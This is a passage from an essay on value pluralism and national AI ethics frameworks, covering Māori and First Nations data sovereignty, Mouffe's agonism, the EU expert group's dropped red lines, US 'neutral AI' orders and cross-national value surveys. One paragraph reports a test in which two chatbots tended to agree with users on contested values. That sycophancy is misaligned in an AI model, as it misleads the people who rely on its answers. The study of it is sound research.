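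Australians also voted in October 2023 on whether to create a permanent Indigenous body that could advise Parliament and the government. About 60% voted against guaranteeing even this advisory role, which carried no veto.

First Nations in Canada have had their own data principles since 1998: ownership, control, access and possession. Possession means physically holding the data, which is the surest way to control it. When Parliament considered an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, the Assembly of First Nations, which represents First Nations chiefs, complained that the government had not properly consulted First Nations and that the bill did not respect their authority over their data. The bill lapsed in January 2025, largely for unrelated reasons.

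Canada's directive on automated decisions by federal agencies covers explanations and peer review in more detail than New Zealand's Charter. But Bocacao points out that, unlike the Charter, it doesn't require developers to consider Indigenous perspectives. An Indigenous patient could reasonably prefer the directive because it is more likely to get her a proper explanation, or the Charter because it at least acknowledges that her people have a claim.

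### Guidance from religious bodies

Religious organizations have also written rules for AI, but have mostly used them to advise their own members or persuade the whole country.

In September 2023, scholars of Nahdlatul Ulama, Indonesia's largest Muslim organization, concluded that Muslims should not rely on AI for religious rulings. Three months later the government issued its circular on AI ethics. None of the circular's nine values concerns religious rulings, but believers don't need the state's help to follow the scholars' advice, since they can ask a cleric instead of a chatbot.

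Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, sat on a House of Lords committee on AI and published ten "commandments" for the technology in early 2018. The ninth was that "the autonomous power to hurt or destroy" should never belong to AI. The committee's report that April proposed five principles, and the fifth was almost identical but added deception. Croft may have influenced the committee, or he may have picked up the idea from its discussions. He had a seat because the Church of England has bishops in the House of Lords, a privilege that British Muslims and Hindus don't have. The government did not include the ban in the five principles it published in 2023, which cover safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and ways to contest decisions.

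These cases suggest that religious communities need their own standing less often than Indigenous peoples do. Croft's commandments were meant for everyone, so they had to win general support anyway. The exception is when a religious community runs a public service, such as the faith school with 100 places, and may want its own rules for a system the state pays for.

### Who speaks for the community

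Any agreement with a community needs somebody to sign it on the community's behalf, and Māori data sovereignty has several advocates. Te Mana Raraunga is a network of experts, and Te Kāhui Raraunga works for tribal leaders. Māori researchers at the University of Waikato have published principles for algorithms. Waatea News' *Indigenous AI Framework Offers Path for Māori* (2026) describes a framework by Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori technology expert, for testing whether AI systems respect Māori custom. These advocates agree about a great deal, but a ministry that could choose which of them to deal with might choose whichever asked for least.

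Governments sometimes try to decide who the other party is. Ngāpuhi, New Zealand's largest *iwi* (tribe), contains many *hapū* (subtribes). Shortly before the November 2026 election, Shane Jones of the New Zealand First party promised a bill to make Ngāpuhi accept a single settlement of its historical claims under the Treaty. According to News Wire's *NZ First bill would force single Ngāpuhi Treaty settlement* (2026), Ngāpuhi would have to settle as one commercial entity, and the bill would not mention the sovereignty of the *hapū*. If governments took the same approach to data, an official could get one signature covering the medical records of people who have never agreed that they have one leader.

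Defenders can fairly reply that national governments also speak for people who voted against them, and nobody concludes from this that a country should have no representatives. Different bodies can also do different jobs. A *hapū* might decide about recordings of its own elders, while a national forum negotiates about hospital records. But Māori who live in cities and have lost touch with their *iwi* would still need another way to take part, as would anyone who thinks the leaders are wrong.

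### Members who disagree

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin raised this last concern in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997). She argued that many cultures aim partly to control women, and that much of this control happens at home, where outsiders don't see it. A group's spokespeople are often its older men, so a state that gives the group more power may be giving these men more power over their wives and daughters.

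Kymlicka distinguished between external protections, which shield a group from the decisions of the larger society, and internal restrictions, which limit what its members may do. He supported the first kind of claim a group might make and thought liberals should generally reject the second. Okin replied that the distinction misses informal pressure within families, which can restrict a girl's life without any official rule.

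A decision about data can protect a community while restricting its members. Suppose an *iwi* refuses to let a drug company train a system on its members' genetic records. This protects the *iwi* from the company, but it also stops a woman with a rare cancer from contributing her own records, even though she badly wants to. Letting each person decide isn't a complete solution, because her genes reveal a good deal about her sisters, who may not want the company to know it. The Human Rights Commission reports a working rule from two Māori frameworks that individual rights are balanced against those of the collective, and that in some contexts the collective's rights will prevail. The rule allows for the conflict, but it doesn't settle whether the woman's case is one of those contexts.

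Groups also decide who their members are. Julia Martinez's tribe accepted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did. She sued, and in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978) the US Supreme Court ruled that federal courts could not hear her case. If a tribe with such a rule controlled its members' data, children like hers would have no say over records about their own family.

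Okin recommended that women, especially younger women, take part in negotiations over group rights. Drafters could require this of any body that holds authority under a framework. They could also let each member appeal to someone outside the group and choose the national rules over the community's. Okin doubted that the right to leave a group was enough on its own, since a girl with little schooling and no money can't easily leave her family. Choosing the national data rule at a clinic is much easier than leaving a community, at least if her relatives don't find out.

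### Many rules for one system

Separate rules work best when they apply to separate systems. Te Hiku Media, a Māori media organization, can follow its own principles without anyone else adopting them because it built its own speech recognition system for the Māori language. According to MBIE, the system can transcribe Māori with 92% accuracy. Te Hiku Media controls the data, runs its transcription service on dedicated machines in New Zealand, and uses a license intended to return the benefits to the people who provided the recordings.

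Most public services will use one system for everybody, often an imported one. Sophie Bradwell-Pollack, an adviser at the Human Rights Commission, accepts that New Zealand can't always control how others build the technology but says it can decide how to use and govern it. A hospital could, for example, send a Māori patient's complaint to a panel with Māori members without changing the software. Rules about training data are harder to vary by community. Once a developer trains a model on a people's records, deleting the records doesn't remove what the model learned from them, so consent has to come before training. Refusing also carries a risk, because a system trained on few Māori patients' records may diagnose Māori patients badly.

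*Principles of Māori Algorithmic Sovereignty* (2023), by the Tikanga in Technology researchers at Waikato, asserts a Māori right to control an algorithm's development and use, including its design and inputs. Two peoples can't both have that control over the same system, although each can have it over a system of its own.

Canada has more than 600 First Nations. If each could veto a national health model, and each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance of no veto would be about one in 400. If each decided only whether to contribute its own data, about 594 would take part and six would stay out, which is a much better arrangement.

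This solution works only if the thing in dispute can be divided, as data often can but places at a single school can't. If the smaller community had authority over admissions and put its own children first, the larger community would be left with only 20 places. The Dutch made a similar arrangement acceptable by paying for both kinds of school. A ministry that can't afford a second school will need one admission rule, and the two communities will have to agree on it or let somebody else decide.

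## The case for keeping disagreement open

Governments usually present a national AI ethics framework as a set of values that the whole country shares. Agonists object to this presentation more than to the decisions behind it. They think a framework should show where people disagreed and who lost, and give the losers a way to reopen the question.

### Mouffe's objection to consensus

In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000), Mouffe argued against Rawls and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who both hoped that free and equal citizens could reason their way to principles acceptable to everyone. She started from value pluralism, which she took to mean that discussion won't always lead people to agree, even about justice. Because somebody has to act, discussions still end with someone choosing one option and excluding the others. Mouffe therefore called any consensus the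 "temporary result of a provisional hegemony", meaning that one group's view dominates for now.

Rawls could have accepted that decisions have losers, but Mouffe also claims that describing the result as a rational or moral consensus hides the loss. Suppose a ministry announces that all reasonable people accept its seven principles. A citizen who rejects one of them then looks unreasonable, when in fact she was outvoted. The ministry can also more easily avoid responsibility for its choice. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) share some of this suspicion in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, although they defend a kind of consensus themselves. They point out that Rawls defined reasonable people as those committed to basic liberal principles, so their agreement on a liberal idea of justice is unsurprising.

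Mouffe wanted conflict to have limits. She distinguished an enemy, whom people try to destroy, from an adversary, whose ideas they fight without questioning the adversary's right to defend them. Adversaries all accept liberty and equality but disagree about what these require, and Mouffe called this a "conflictual consensus". She also accepted that a society has to keep some positions out of public debate, but she thought people should admit that drawing this line is a political choice.

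She predicted that too much emphasis on consensus would make citizens apathetic and drive some toward religious or ethnic extremism. Her essay offers little evidence for this, and a public fight over a language clause could just as easily inflame people. Her point about hidden losers doesn't depend on the prediction.

### Two kinds of fairness at one college

Another objection is that drafters often agree on words whose meaning they still dispute. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) warned in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* that high-level principles can make a debate look settled when people have only postponed it. Almost anyone can endorse AI "for the benefit of humanity", because the phrase commits them to very little. A promise not to develop autonomous weapons is specific enough to hold a company to, and many people oppose it.

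Some of the hidden conflicts are between two values. A British parliamentary committee said in 2018 that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it can generate a full explanation of its decisions. Whittlestone and colleagues replied that some systems diagnose illness more accurately than doctors but can't generate such an explanation, and that patients might reasonably want to use them. Other conflicts are about what a single value means. Petersen (2021), in *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, calls these conceptual conflicts. They are easier to miss because everyone uses the same word.

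Here is an example of a conceptual conflict about fairness. A nursing college uses an AI system to fill 100 places. It gets 200 applications from lowlanders, who speak the national language, and 200 from highlanders, who speak another. The entrance test is in the national language, and 150 lowlanders and 50 highlanders pass. The framework tells the college to treat both language groups fairly.

| What "fairly" means | Places for lowlanders | Places for highlanders |
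|---|---|---|
| The college admits the same share of all applicants from each group | 50 | 50 |
| The college admits the same share of those who pass from each group | 75 | 25 |

Computer scientists call the first definition demographic parity and the second equal opportunity. Both have a good defense. Under equal opportunity, everyone who passes the test has one chance in two of getting in, whatever their language. Under demographic parity, if the college takes only people who passed, it admits every highlander who passed but only one in three of the lowlanders who did. A lowlander could fairly complain about that, and a highlander could fairly reply that equal opportunity admits three lowlanders for every highlander, though equal numbers applied, and that the test partly measures how well people speak the lowlanders' language.

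The college can't avoid the choice with better software. To satisfy both definitions, it would have to reject at least 33 highlanders who passed and admit 33 who failed, which nobody wants.

People who agree on the second definition may still disagree about the test. If the college let everyone take it in their own language, and 100 highlanders passed, the same definition would give 60 places to lowlanders and 40 to highlanders. So the highlanders could get 25, 40 or 50 places, and the whole drafting committee could have voted for the word "fairly" without noticing that they disagreed.

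### How the EU group lost its red lines

Drafters can also reach agreement by removing whatever some of them oppose. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger says this happened to the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines. He belonged to the 52-member High-Level Expert Group that wrote them.

In his newspaper article *Ethics washing made in Europe*, Metzinger recalls that he and a colleague from industry were assigned to draft "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. The group's chair, formerly of Nokia, asked whether they could drop the word "non-negotiable". Many industry representatives then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines", and the published text uses "critical concerns" instead. On 19 March 2019, three weeks before publication, Metzinger (2019) showed a slide at the European Parliament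 stating that there were no longer any non-negotiable red lines.

Metzinger lost the argument he describes, but he has some support. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who worked with him on text that the group did not adopt, shares his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019). AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, which draws on interviews with Metzinger and other members of the group, blames industry in its headline. The digital rights group Access Now responded to the guidelines in *Algorithmic accountability* by urging the European Commission to set red lines itself.

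In an extract published as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger calls the guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud" but also the best in the world on the subject. Defenders of consensus may well be right that 52 people with very different interests would never have agreed on bans, and that imperfect guidelines were better than none. But the finished guidelines don't mention that members proposed bans and lost, and the public knows this because Metzinger wrote to a newspaper.

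The agreement was also less solid than it looked. In *Talking Past Each Other?*, Evers compared what the Commission, Google and Microsoft wrote about ethical AI before and after the Commission proposed a binding law in 2021. While the rules were voluntary, their language and assumptions largely matched. After the proposal, they began to disagree openly about what they wanted. Evers studied only two companies, chose the themes alone, and says other causes can't be ruled out. Still, the result is what we would expect if people had agreed on the earlier principles partly because agreeing didn't bind them to anything.

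The EU's AI Act, which legislators passed by majority vote in 2024, bans some kinds of social scoring. It excludes military uses, so it does not ban autonomous weapons. Metzinger's red lines included both. The ban on social scoring became law through ordinary political conflict after the search for consensus had failed to produce it.

### The American dispute over neutral AI

In the United States, people disagree even about which values belong on the list. In October 2022, President Biden's White House published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, asking developers to prevent discrimination and to design systems "in an equitable way". In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), the order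 names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of the ideological bias it is meant to keep out. In its AI plan, published the same day, the administration recommended deleting references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's main guide to managing AI risk.

The order allows federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". In December, the president's budget director issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It says that models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas" (GovExec, *White House instructs agencies to stop using ‘biased’ AI*, 2025). Companies could lose federal contracts if the government decides their models break the rules (Axios, *White House issues federal agency guidance against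 "woke" AI*, 2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies (Digital Policy Alert, *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*).

The order mentions an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures of them. Supporters of the order can reasonably expect the software a government buys to get history right. But "neutral" is as open to dispute as "fair". Suppose an official at a housing agency asks a model why Black applicants get fewer mortgages. One reader will consider an answer ideological if it stresses discrimination, and another will consider it untrue if it leaves discrimination out. Both can appeal to truth-seeking, so a company that wants the contract has to guess which reader will judge its model.

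The earlier administration listed equity as a value that AI should respect, and less than three years later the other listed it as a bias that AI should avoid. Each administration presented its own side's view as the nation's, which is the practice Mouffe objected to. A reader of either text could easily conclude that Americans had settled the matter.

### Agreement doesn't make a value right

Moral realists, who think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, have a different objection to ethics by consensus. Machidon (2024), in *Upholding human dignity in AI*, argues that it would make human dignity depend on public opinion. Machidon draws on Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, who said in a 2004 debate with Habermas that a majority can govern a country but cannot decide what is morally true.

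Machidon's best example is children's rights, which only 6% of the 200 documents reviewed by Corrêa and colleagues mentioned. This suggests that the people writing the documents had mostly not thought about children, and adding another 200 similar documents would not have helped. The low figure is surely no reason to think that children's rights matter less than transparency.

Machidon mainly criticizes Gabriel, but the criticism is less convincing there because Gabriel wanted agreement reached after reflection, not simply majority opinion. The basic point still holds, because thoughtful people can also agree on something wrong.

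A realist drafting a framework still has to say which moral claims are true, and citizens disagree about that too. Machidon recommends universal principles like those in the UN's human rights documents, and praises the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which representatives of eleven world religions joined in Hiroshima in 2024. Part of the Rome Call's appeal is that so many religions support it. A realist can consistently say that this agreement is evidence for the principles but doesn't make them true, just as astronomers' agreement is evidence about a planet's orbit but doesn't determine it. On that view, consensus is still worth seeking, as long as nobody treats it as final.

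Realists and agonists would write different frameworks. Machidon doesn't want the protection of children to wait for a long political debate, while Mouffe would want to know who decided a principle was beyond debate. But both have reason to preserve dissents, so that later generations can read them. In 1896 the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains, and only Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. The court published his reasons, and in 1954 it ruled against segregation in schools. If the court had published only a unanimous statement of shared values, Harlan's argument would have been much harder to find.

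### What the critics would write instead

A framework that kept disagreement open might say this about the nursing college:

> The college will admit the same share of passing applicants from each language group. We expect this to give about 75 places to lowlanders and 25 to highlanders. Because highland schools have too few teachers, three of our nine members preferred to admit the same share of all applicants from each group, which would give each group 50 places. We will review the rule in 2029, or sooner if fewer than 20 highlanders get in. Any applicant may challenge her result, and either group may challenge the rule.

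This is longer than "the system shall treat both groups fairly", but an engineer could build from it. A highlander would also learn what her group loses under the rule and that some of the drafters agreed with her.

The dissenters' reasons are as useful as their votes. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) give the example of an AI tester who notices a privacy risk that her colleagues miss, because she knows about other datasets that an attacker could combine with the system's output. A majority vote would treat her as an outlier, but if the testers had to give reasons, her colleagues could see that she was right. Reasons can also expose a bad dissent, and Fazelpour and Fleisher don't think that every minority view deserves to be kept. Where experts agree for good reasons, giving equal space to an outlier would mislead people.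 Their paper is about building AI systems, but a drafting committee faces much the same problem.

The last sentence of the clause gives two rights because a right to challenge a result often isn't enough. A highlander who appeals against her rejection will lose if the college applied the rule correctly, even though her real complaint is about the rule. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, describes this problem in systems that let people contest outputs but not categories. In one project, residents and community groups came up with 634 ideas about good public spaces, which workshops reduced to six criteria such as safety and comfort. Participants then compared thousands of pairs of images, and a majority vote turned their answers into training data. They often chose "neutral", which might have meant that the images were equally good, that they couldn't tell, or that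 the question made no sense to them, but the training method favored a clear winner.

Mushkani accepts that AI systems have to simplify, and considers this acceptable when the system has a limited purpose, its makers explain their choices and record the alternatives and dissents, and the people it affects can appeal or get the categories revised. Mushkani presents the wider scheme as an audit guide that still needs validation. *The urban right to AI* (2026) goes further by proposing that cities specify when officials may and may not combine people's judgments into a single score. This might matter for a map that rates streets as "safe", because a street that feels safe to a shopkeeper may not feel safe to a teenager whom the police often stop there.

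Publishing all this does little good if people can't act on it. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) calls transparency meaningful only if it connects with people's lives and helps them act. For the highlanders, this would mean a notice in their own language with the review date and the name of the office that hears challenges.

Chatbots could help keep disagreement open or get in the way. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* includes a small test of two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, on questions about contested values. Both tended to go along with the user, and they did poorly at changing their position for good reasons rather than just under pressure. If the college's chatbot behaved like this, it would agree with a highland mother that the rule is unfair, agree with her lowland neighbor that it is fair,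 and tell neither that the drafters had disagreed.

### Agreeing on what people may disagree about

Dryzek and Niemeyer think that much of the conflict between consensus and pluralism disappears once we distinguish two levels of agreement. People can disagree about what to do while agreeing on which values, beliefs and options deserve consideration. Dryzek and Niemeyer call agreement on what deserves consideration meta-consensus, and divide it into three types, one each for values, beliefs and options.

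| Kind of meta-consensus | What people agree on | At the nursing college |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | Which values are legitimate, though not which comes first | Equal shares and test results both deserve weight |
| Epistemic | Which disputed beliefs are credible | The test may partly measure language skill |
| Preference | Which options are acceptable, and what the choice is about | Highlanders should get between 25 and 50 places |

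In Colorado, a mediator brought together 60 to 70 people to advise the state on HIV and AIDS, including gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. One activist refused to go on until the group stopped treating AIDS as a moral issue, but for the Christians it was entirely a moral issue. Neither side converted the other. They eventually agreed in writing that prevention should suit communities with "a range of moral perspectives", and recommended both moral education in schools and sexually explicit material for gay men. Each side still objected to one of those recommendations. After the agreement, an argument began about whether being gay was a lifestyle choice, and the mediator suggested that everyone go home.

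Each side accepted only that the other's values had a place in public policy. This differs from an overlapping consensus, in which both sides would have shared the principles behind the measures.

Dryzek and Niemeyer also have a good reply to Mouffe. She needs some agreement about which positions are legitimate in order to distinguish adversaries from enemies, so her "conflictual consensus" is already close to a meta-consensus. She could answer that any such agreement excludes someone. They concede this, and they accept that agonists may want to treat the agreement as provisional and that politicians can manipulate it. One of their examples is James Watt, a US interior secretary who once tried to distinguish between Americans and environmentalists, as if environmental values had no place in the country. The American guidance on AI does something similar when it classes diversity, equity and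 inclusion with dogma. Some conservatives would say that progressives had earlier treated the conservative idea of fairness, that institutions should ignore race, as mere prejudice. If both complaints are right, the country lacks a meta-consensus, and a recorded dissent would not supply one.

Meta-consensus is therefore a realistic aim for a framework, though perhaps not an easy one. *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) treats it as an ideal outcome of public deliberation. Meta-consensus would narrow the highlanders' share to between 25 and 50 places, but the college would still have to choose a number.

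### Officials still need a rule

The college opens in September, and its software needs a single rule by then. Officials can reasonably say that a list of disagreements doesn't help them. The sample clause partly answers this objection because it contains a rule. Mouffe didn't object to closing a discussion, as long as the people who close it take responsibility. Petersen adds that if we refused to use AI wherever values conflict, we would probably never use it. He thinks decision-makers should accept that some conflicts have no resolution, since ranking the values or reducing them to one works better in philosophy than in real decisions.

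Whittlestone and colleagues offer officials more practical advice, which is to check whether a conflict is unavoidable before choosing a side. The college can't give both groups the places they want while it has only 100. But it can hire someone to translate the test, which would remove one of the highlanders' complaints. If more research might resolve a conflict, a government can also delay using the system.

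Review dates are riskier than they look because a clause that comes up for review in 2029 gives another chance both to the highlanders and to anyone who thinks 25 places are too many. Organizations with lawyers and lobbyists will usually make better use of a review than a small community can. If Metzinger had won his red lines with a review every three years, the companies that opposed them would have returned each time. Māori already face something similar in the New Zealand government's review of Treaty references. A community that has finally won a protection may want the question closed. It is probably sensible to exempt basic protections from regular reviews and keep reviewing rules like the college's, although people will disagree about which protections are basic.

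## How far people within one country disagree about values and AI

The choice between the five positions depends partly on three questions of fact: how far people within one country disagree, whether public consultation can find shared values without inventing them, and whether a country's diversity affects the finished framework. The first matters to all five positions. If citizens mostly agree, drafters can probably write one list that satisfies nearly everyone. If citizens disagree along religious or ethnic lines, the case for giving communities their own standing is stronger. But if people disagree with members of their own group about as much as with everyone else, a seat for each group won't represent most of the disagreement.

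### Differences between countries and within them

Researchers who study values usually ask people how important something like obedience or freedom is to them, and then measure how spread out the answers are. The standard measure is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. For countries of equal size, the total variance is the sum of two parts. One part, $V_{\text{between}}$, is the variance of the countries' averages around the overall average. The other, $V_{\text{within}}$, is the variance of individuals around their own country's average. The share of the differences that lies between countries is then

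$$\text{between-country share} = \frac{V_{\text{between}}}{V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}}$$

Suppose four people in each of two countries rate the importance of obedience from 1 to 10.

| Country | Ratings | Average | Variance within the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 5, 7 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 4, 6, 6, 8 | 6 | 2 |

The overall average is 5.5 and each country's average is 0.5 away from it, so the variance between countries is 0.25, or about 11% of the total variance of 2.25. People in country B care more about obedience on average, but if we pair each person from A with each person from B, the person from A gives the higher rating in 5 of the 16 pairs.

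Fellow citizens may hold similar views even when differences between countries account for only a small share of the variation in survey answers. If everyone in two countries answered 5 or 6, that share could be small although nobody disagreed much. People who misread a question or tick boxes at random also add to the variance within their country, so surveys tend to overstate how much of the variation is real disagreement among compatriots.

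### What the value surveys found

*Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) used three datasets that measured values in different ways. One covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, another covered representative samples totalling 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and the third covered 84,887 people in 62 countries from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. According to the summary in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018), a person's country explained on average only 2–12% of the differences in values between individuals. The invented countries A and B are therefore near the top of this range.

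Fischer and Schwartz also found more consensus than disagreement about which values come first. People nearly everywhere rated values related to autonomy, relationships and competence as highly important. Only conformity seemed like a value that people might share within a country but that might differ between countries. Comparing oneself with one's neighbors could hide real differences between countries, since someone in a very obedient society might rate her own obedience as moderate. Fischer and Schwartz tested for this effect and ruled it out as an explanation.

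This is encouraging for defenders of a common core, at least when the values are abstract. Countries differ more visibly on specific moral questions. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analyzed answers to 40 World Values Survey questions from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. The countries' averages moved apart on 27 of the questions, and furthest on whether homosexuality is justifiable, where the spread between countries grew by 141%. Between the survey's first round in each country and its latest, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

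Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend in disagreement within countries. Their figures for the gaps between countries measure how far apart the averages are, not how much of the total variation lies between countries, so they don't contradict the 2–12%. They do suggest that borrowing another country's framework is riskier on questions about family and sexuality than on whether people value freedom.

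### Religion and ethnicity

Minkov and Hofstede (2014) found in *Nations Versus Religions* that nationality had a much stronger influence on people's values than religion did. They compared 121 religious groups in 56 nations, using 16 questions about people's own values and the values they wanted children to learn. We would therefore expect Indian Muslims as a group to answer more like Indian Hindus than like Turkish Muslims.

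In *Do religions account for important cultural differences?*, Minkov and Kaasa got an even clearer result when they compared 100 religious groups in 27 African countries on a measure of cultural modernization. Practically every group clustered with groups of other faiths in the same country. They found no cluster of people who shared a religion but lived in different countries.

Nationality explains little of the variation in Fischer and Schwartz's study but much of it in Minkov's two studies, because Minkov's studies compare group averages. Averaging removes the differences between individuals, which Fischer and Schwartz found to be most of the variation. Nationality explains the remaining differences between groups much better than religion does.

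These results give some support to building a framework on the nation's own values, since people of different faiths in the same country apparently do share some values. But they may share them because they went to similar schools, earn similar wages and live under the same laws, and nothing in the data shows that a founding text is responsible.

Religion makes a difference to some values. *A Threat to the Occident?* (2020) compared Muslim immigrants, Christians and non-religious natives in four West European countries. Muslims gave the most weight to tradition, conformity and security, followed by Christians and then non-religious people. A European drafter who considered only differences between immigrants and natives would miss the disagreement among natives.

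The best evidence on ethnicity comes from *Breakdowns of social consensus*, by the economists Desmet, Ortuño-Ortin and Wacziarg (2016), which used the World Values Survey to calculate how likely two random people in a country are to answer a random question differently, and how much of that disagreement lies between ethnic or language groups. On average, only 1.2% of the disagreement was between groups. Countries with many ethnic groups were no more likely than others to have a wide range of values. Indonesia, which has hundreds of languages, came out as fairly homogeneous in its values, and South Korea as diverse.

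So a drafter in Seoul may have as much reason to worry about disagreement as one in Jakarta. The 1.2% figure is easy to misread, so the table below shows four ways two groups might answer a yes-or-no question and the between-group share each would produce. Desmet and colleagues use the top and bottom rows to explain their measure.

| Who answers yes | Size of the groups | Between-group share |
|---|---|---|
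| Two-thirds of each group | Equal | 0% |
| 55% of one group, 45% of the other | Equal | 1% |
| 80% of the majority, 20% of the minority | Minority is 0.5% of the population | 1.1% |
| All of one group, none of the other | Equal | 100% |

In the second row, the groups differ by only ten percentage points but would reach opposite decisions if each voted separately. In the third row, most members of a minority reject something that most of the country accepts, but the share is still tiny because the minority is so small. An average of 1.2% therefore means that most disagreement in most countries is not ethnic, though some communities may still have distinctive views.

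The overlap between ethnicity and values also varies widely by region. It is smallest in Western Europe and Latin America, and larger in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Where the overlap is larger, civil conflict is more likely and public services are worse. The published version, *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity* (2017), covers 76 countries and adds that ethnic identity is a significant predictor of a person's values, even though values differ much more within groups than between them.

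This evidence weakens one argument for giving communities their own standing, which is that each has its own values. It doesn't affect the argument that communities should have authority over their own affairs. A Māori tribe whose members had the same opinions about privacy as other New Zealanders could still want to decide for itself who uses its members' medical records.

### The same values and different decisions

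People can disagree about which values count and how to rank them, as in the example of the school with 100 places. They can also disagree about what to do in a particular case. Two parents might both put equal chances first but disagree about whether a lottery provides them, if one family lives next door to the school and the other has no bus to get there.

The surveys by Fischer and Schwartz mostly measure how important people consider each value, which also gives a rough ranking. High ratings for both freedom and security are some evidence of what Dryzek and Niemeyer call meta-consensus, but they are weak evidence of what people would want a fraud-detection system to do.

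People who share a value can disagree about how it applies to particular cases. Hanel and colleagues report that Turkish people value equality as much as people in other European countries do, but endorse gender equality less strongly. In most of those countries, people who care more about equality also tend to care more about gender equality, but in Turkey the relationship is slightly negative. A Turkish and a Swedish committee could both vote to include "equality" in an AI framework, then disagree about whether a hiring system that passes over married women violates it.

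Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, mostly students, to describe situations in which a given value matters. The typical situations differed between countries and also varied a great deal within each one. In a second study, the 677 participants could usually match a behavior to the right value, even when only people from another country had thought of that behavior. So people seemed to understand the values in much the same way but associated them with different parts of life. The participants came from one region in each country and were fairly well off, so the variation within a whole country is probably larger.

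Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, tested the connection between values and cases more directly with more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Each person filled in a standard values questionnaire, then chose realistic questions for an AI system, ranked the values that mattered to the answer and wrote a reply.

The questionnaire barely predicted the rankings. When two values conflicted in a concrete situation, a person's questionnaire put them in the right order 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An AI model translated people's own lists of values into the questionnaire's categories, so translation errors may explain some of this. But the rankings also changed with the topic in a way that makes sense. People put conformity ahead of self-direction on questions of law and rights, but far behind it on their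 own life choices.

This is a problem for any government that hopes to survey national values and write the results into a framework as a fixed ranking. It fits Berlin's view that the concrete situation matters most.

People also gave the same answer for different reasons. A participant in Singapore and one in China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The participant in Singapore cared mainly about accuracy, and the one in China about public safety and social order. They could vote for the same rule, as Rawls or Sunstein would have hoped, but they might disagree about whether to hold a newspaper responsible for an accurate story that caused a panic.

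Yao and colleagues also found that, on the questionnaire, the average gap between demographic groups within one culture, such as the young and the old, was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between cultures. With roughly 150 people or a few more in each country, some of these groups must have been small, and small samples produce gaps by chance. Even so, a framework that treated "Korean values" as uniform would be hard to defend.

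### The Moral Machine

The most famous attempt to measure moral disagreement about AI, now mainly of historical interest, is the Moral Machine, a game that MIT researchers put online in 2016. The brakes of a self-driving car have failed, and the player chooses who dies, for instance the passengers or pedestrians crossing against the light. By the time Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018, players in 233 countries and territories had made about 40 million choices.

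Players generally preferred to save people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues sorted countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Players' age, gender, education, income, politics and religiousness made little difference, and none reversed a preference.

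The players' answers are only weak evidence that people within a country agree, because the sample was poor. The players found the website themselves and were not selected to represent their countries. Most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. A devout student in Jakarta and his secular classmate may well agree more than their grandmothers would, so the sample may understate disagreement within a country.

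The game also gave players no way to say that both groups should be treated equally. In 2020, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray repeated the exercise with that option added, and most people chose it on matters such as gender, age and social status. Many players who had seemed to want cars to value a doctor's life above a homeless person's may have picked one only because the game required it. A ministry that had based a rule on the original result would have adopted one that most people didn't want.

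### What people want from chatbots

Researchers have more recently asked people to compare answers from chatbots, which more people use. In 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released PRISM, for which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the replies. PRISM records who gave each rating, so other researchers can look for differences between groups. But only the person who wrote a prompt rated the replies to it, so PRISM can't show whether two people would have disagreed about the same answers.

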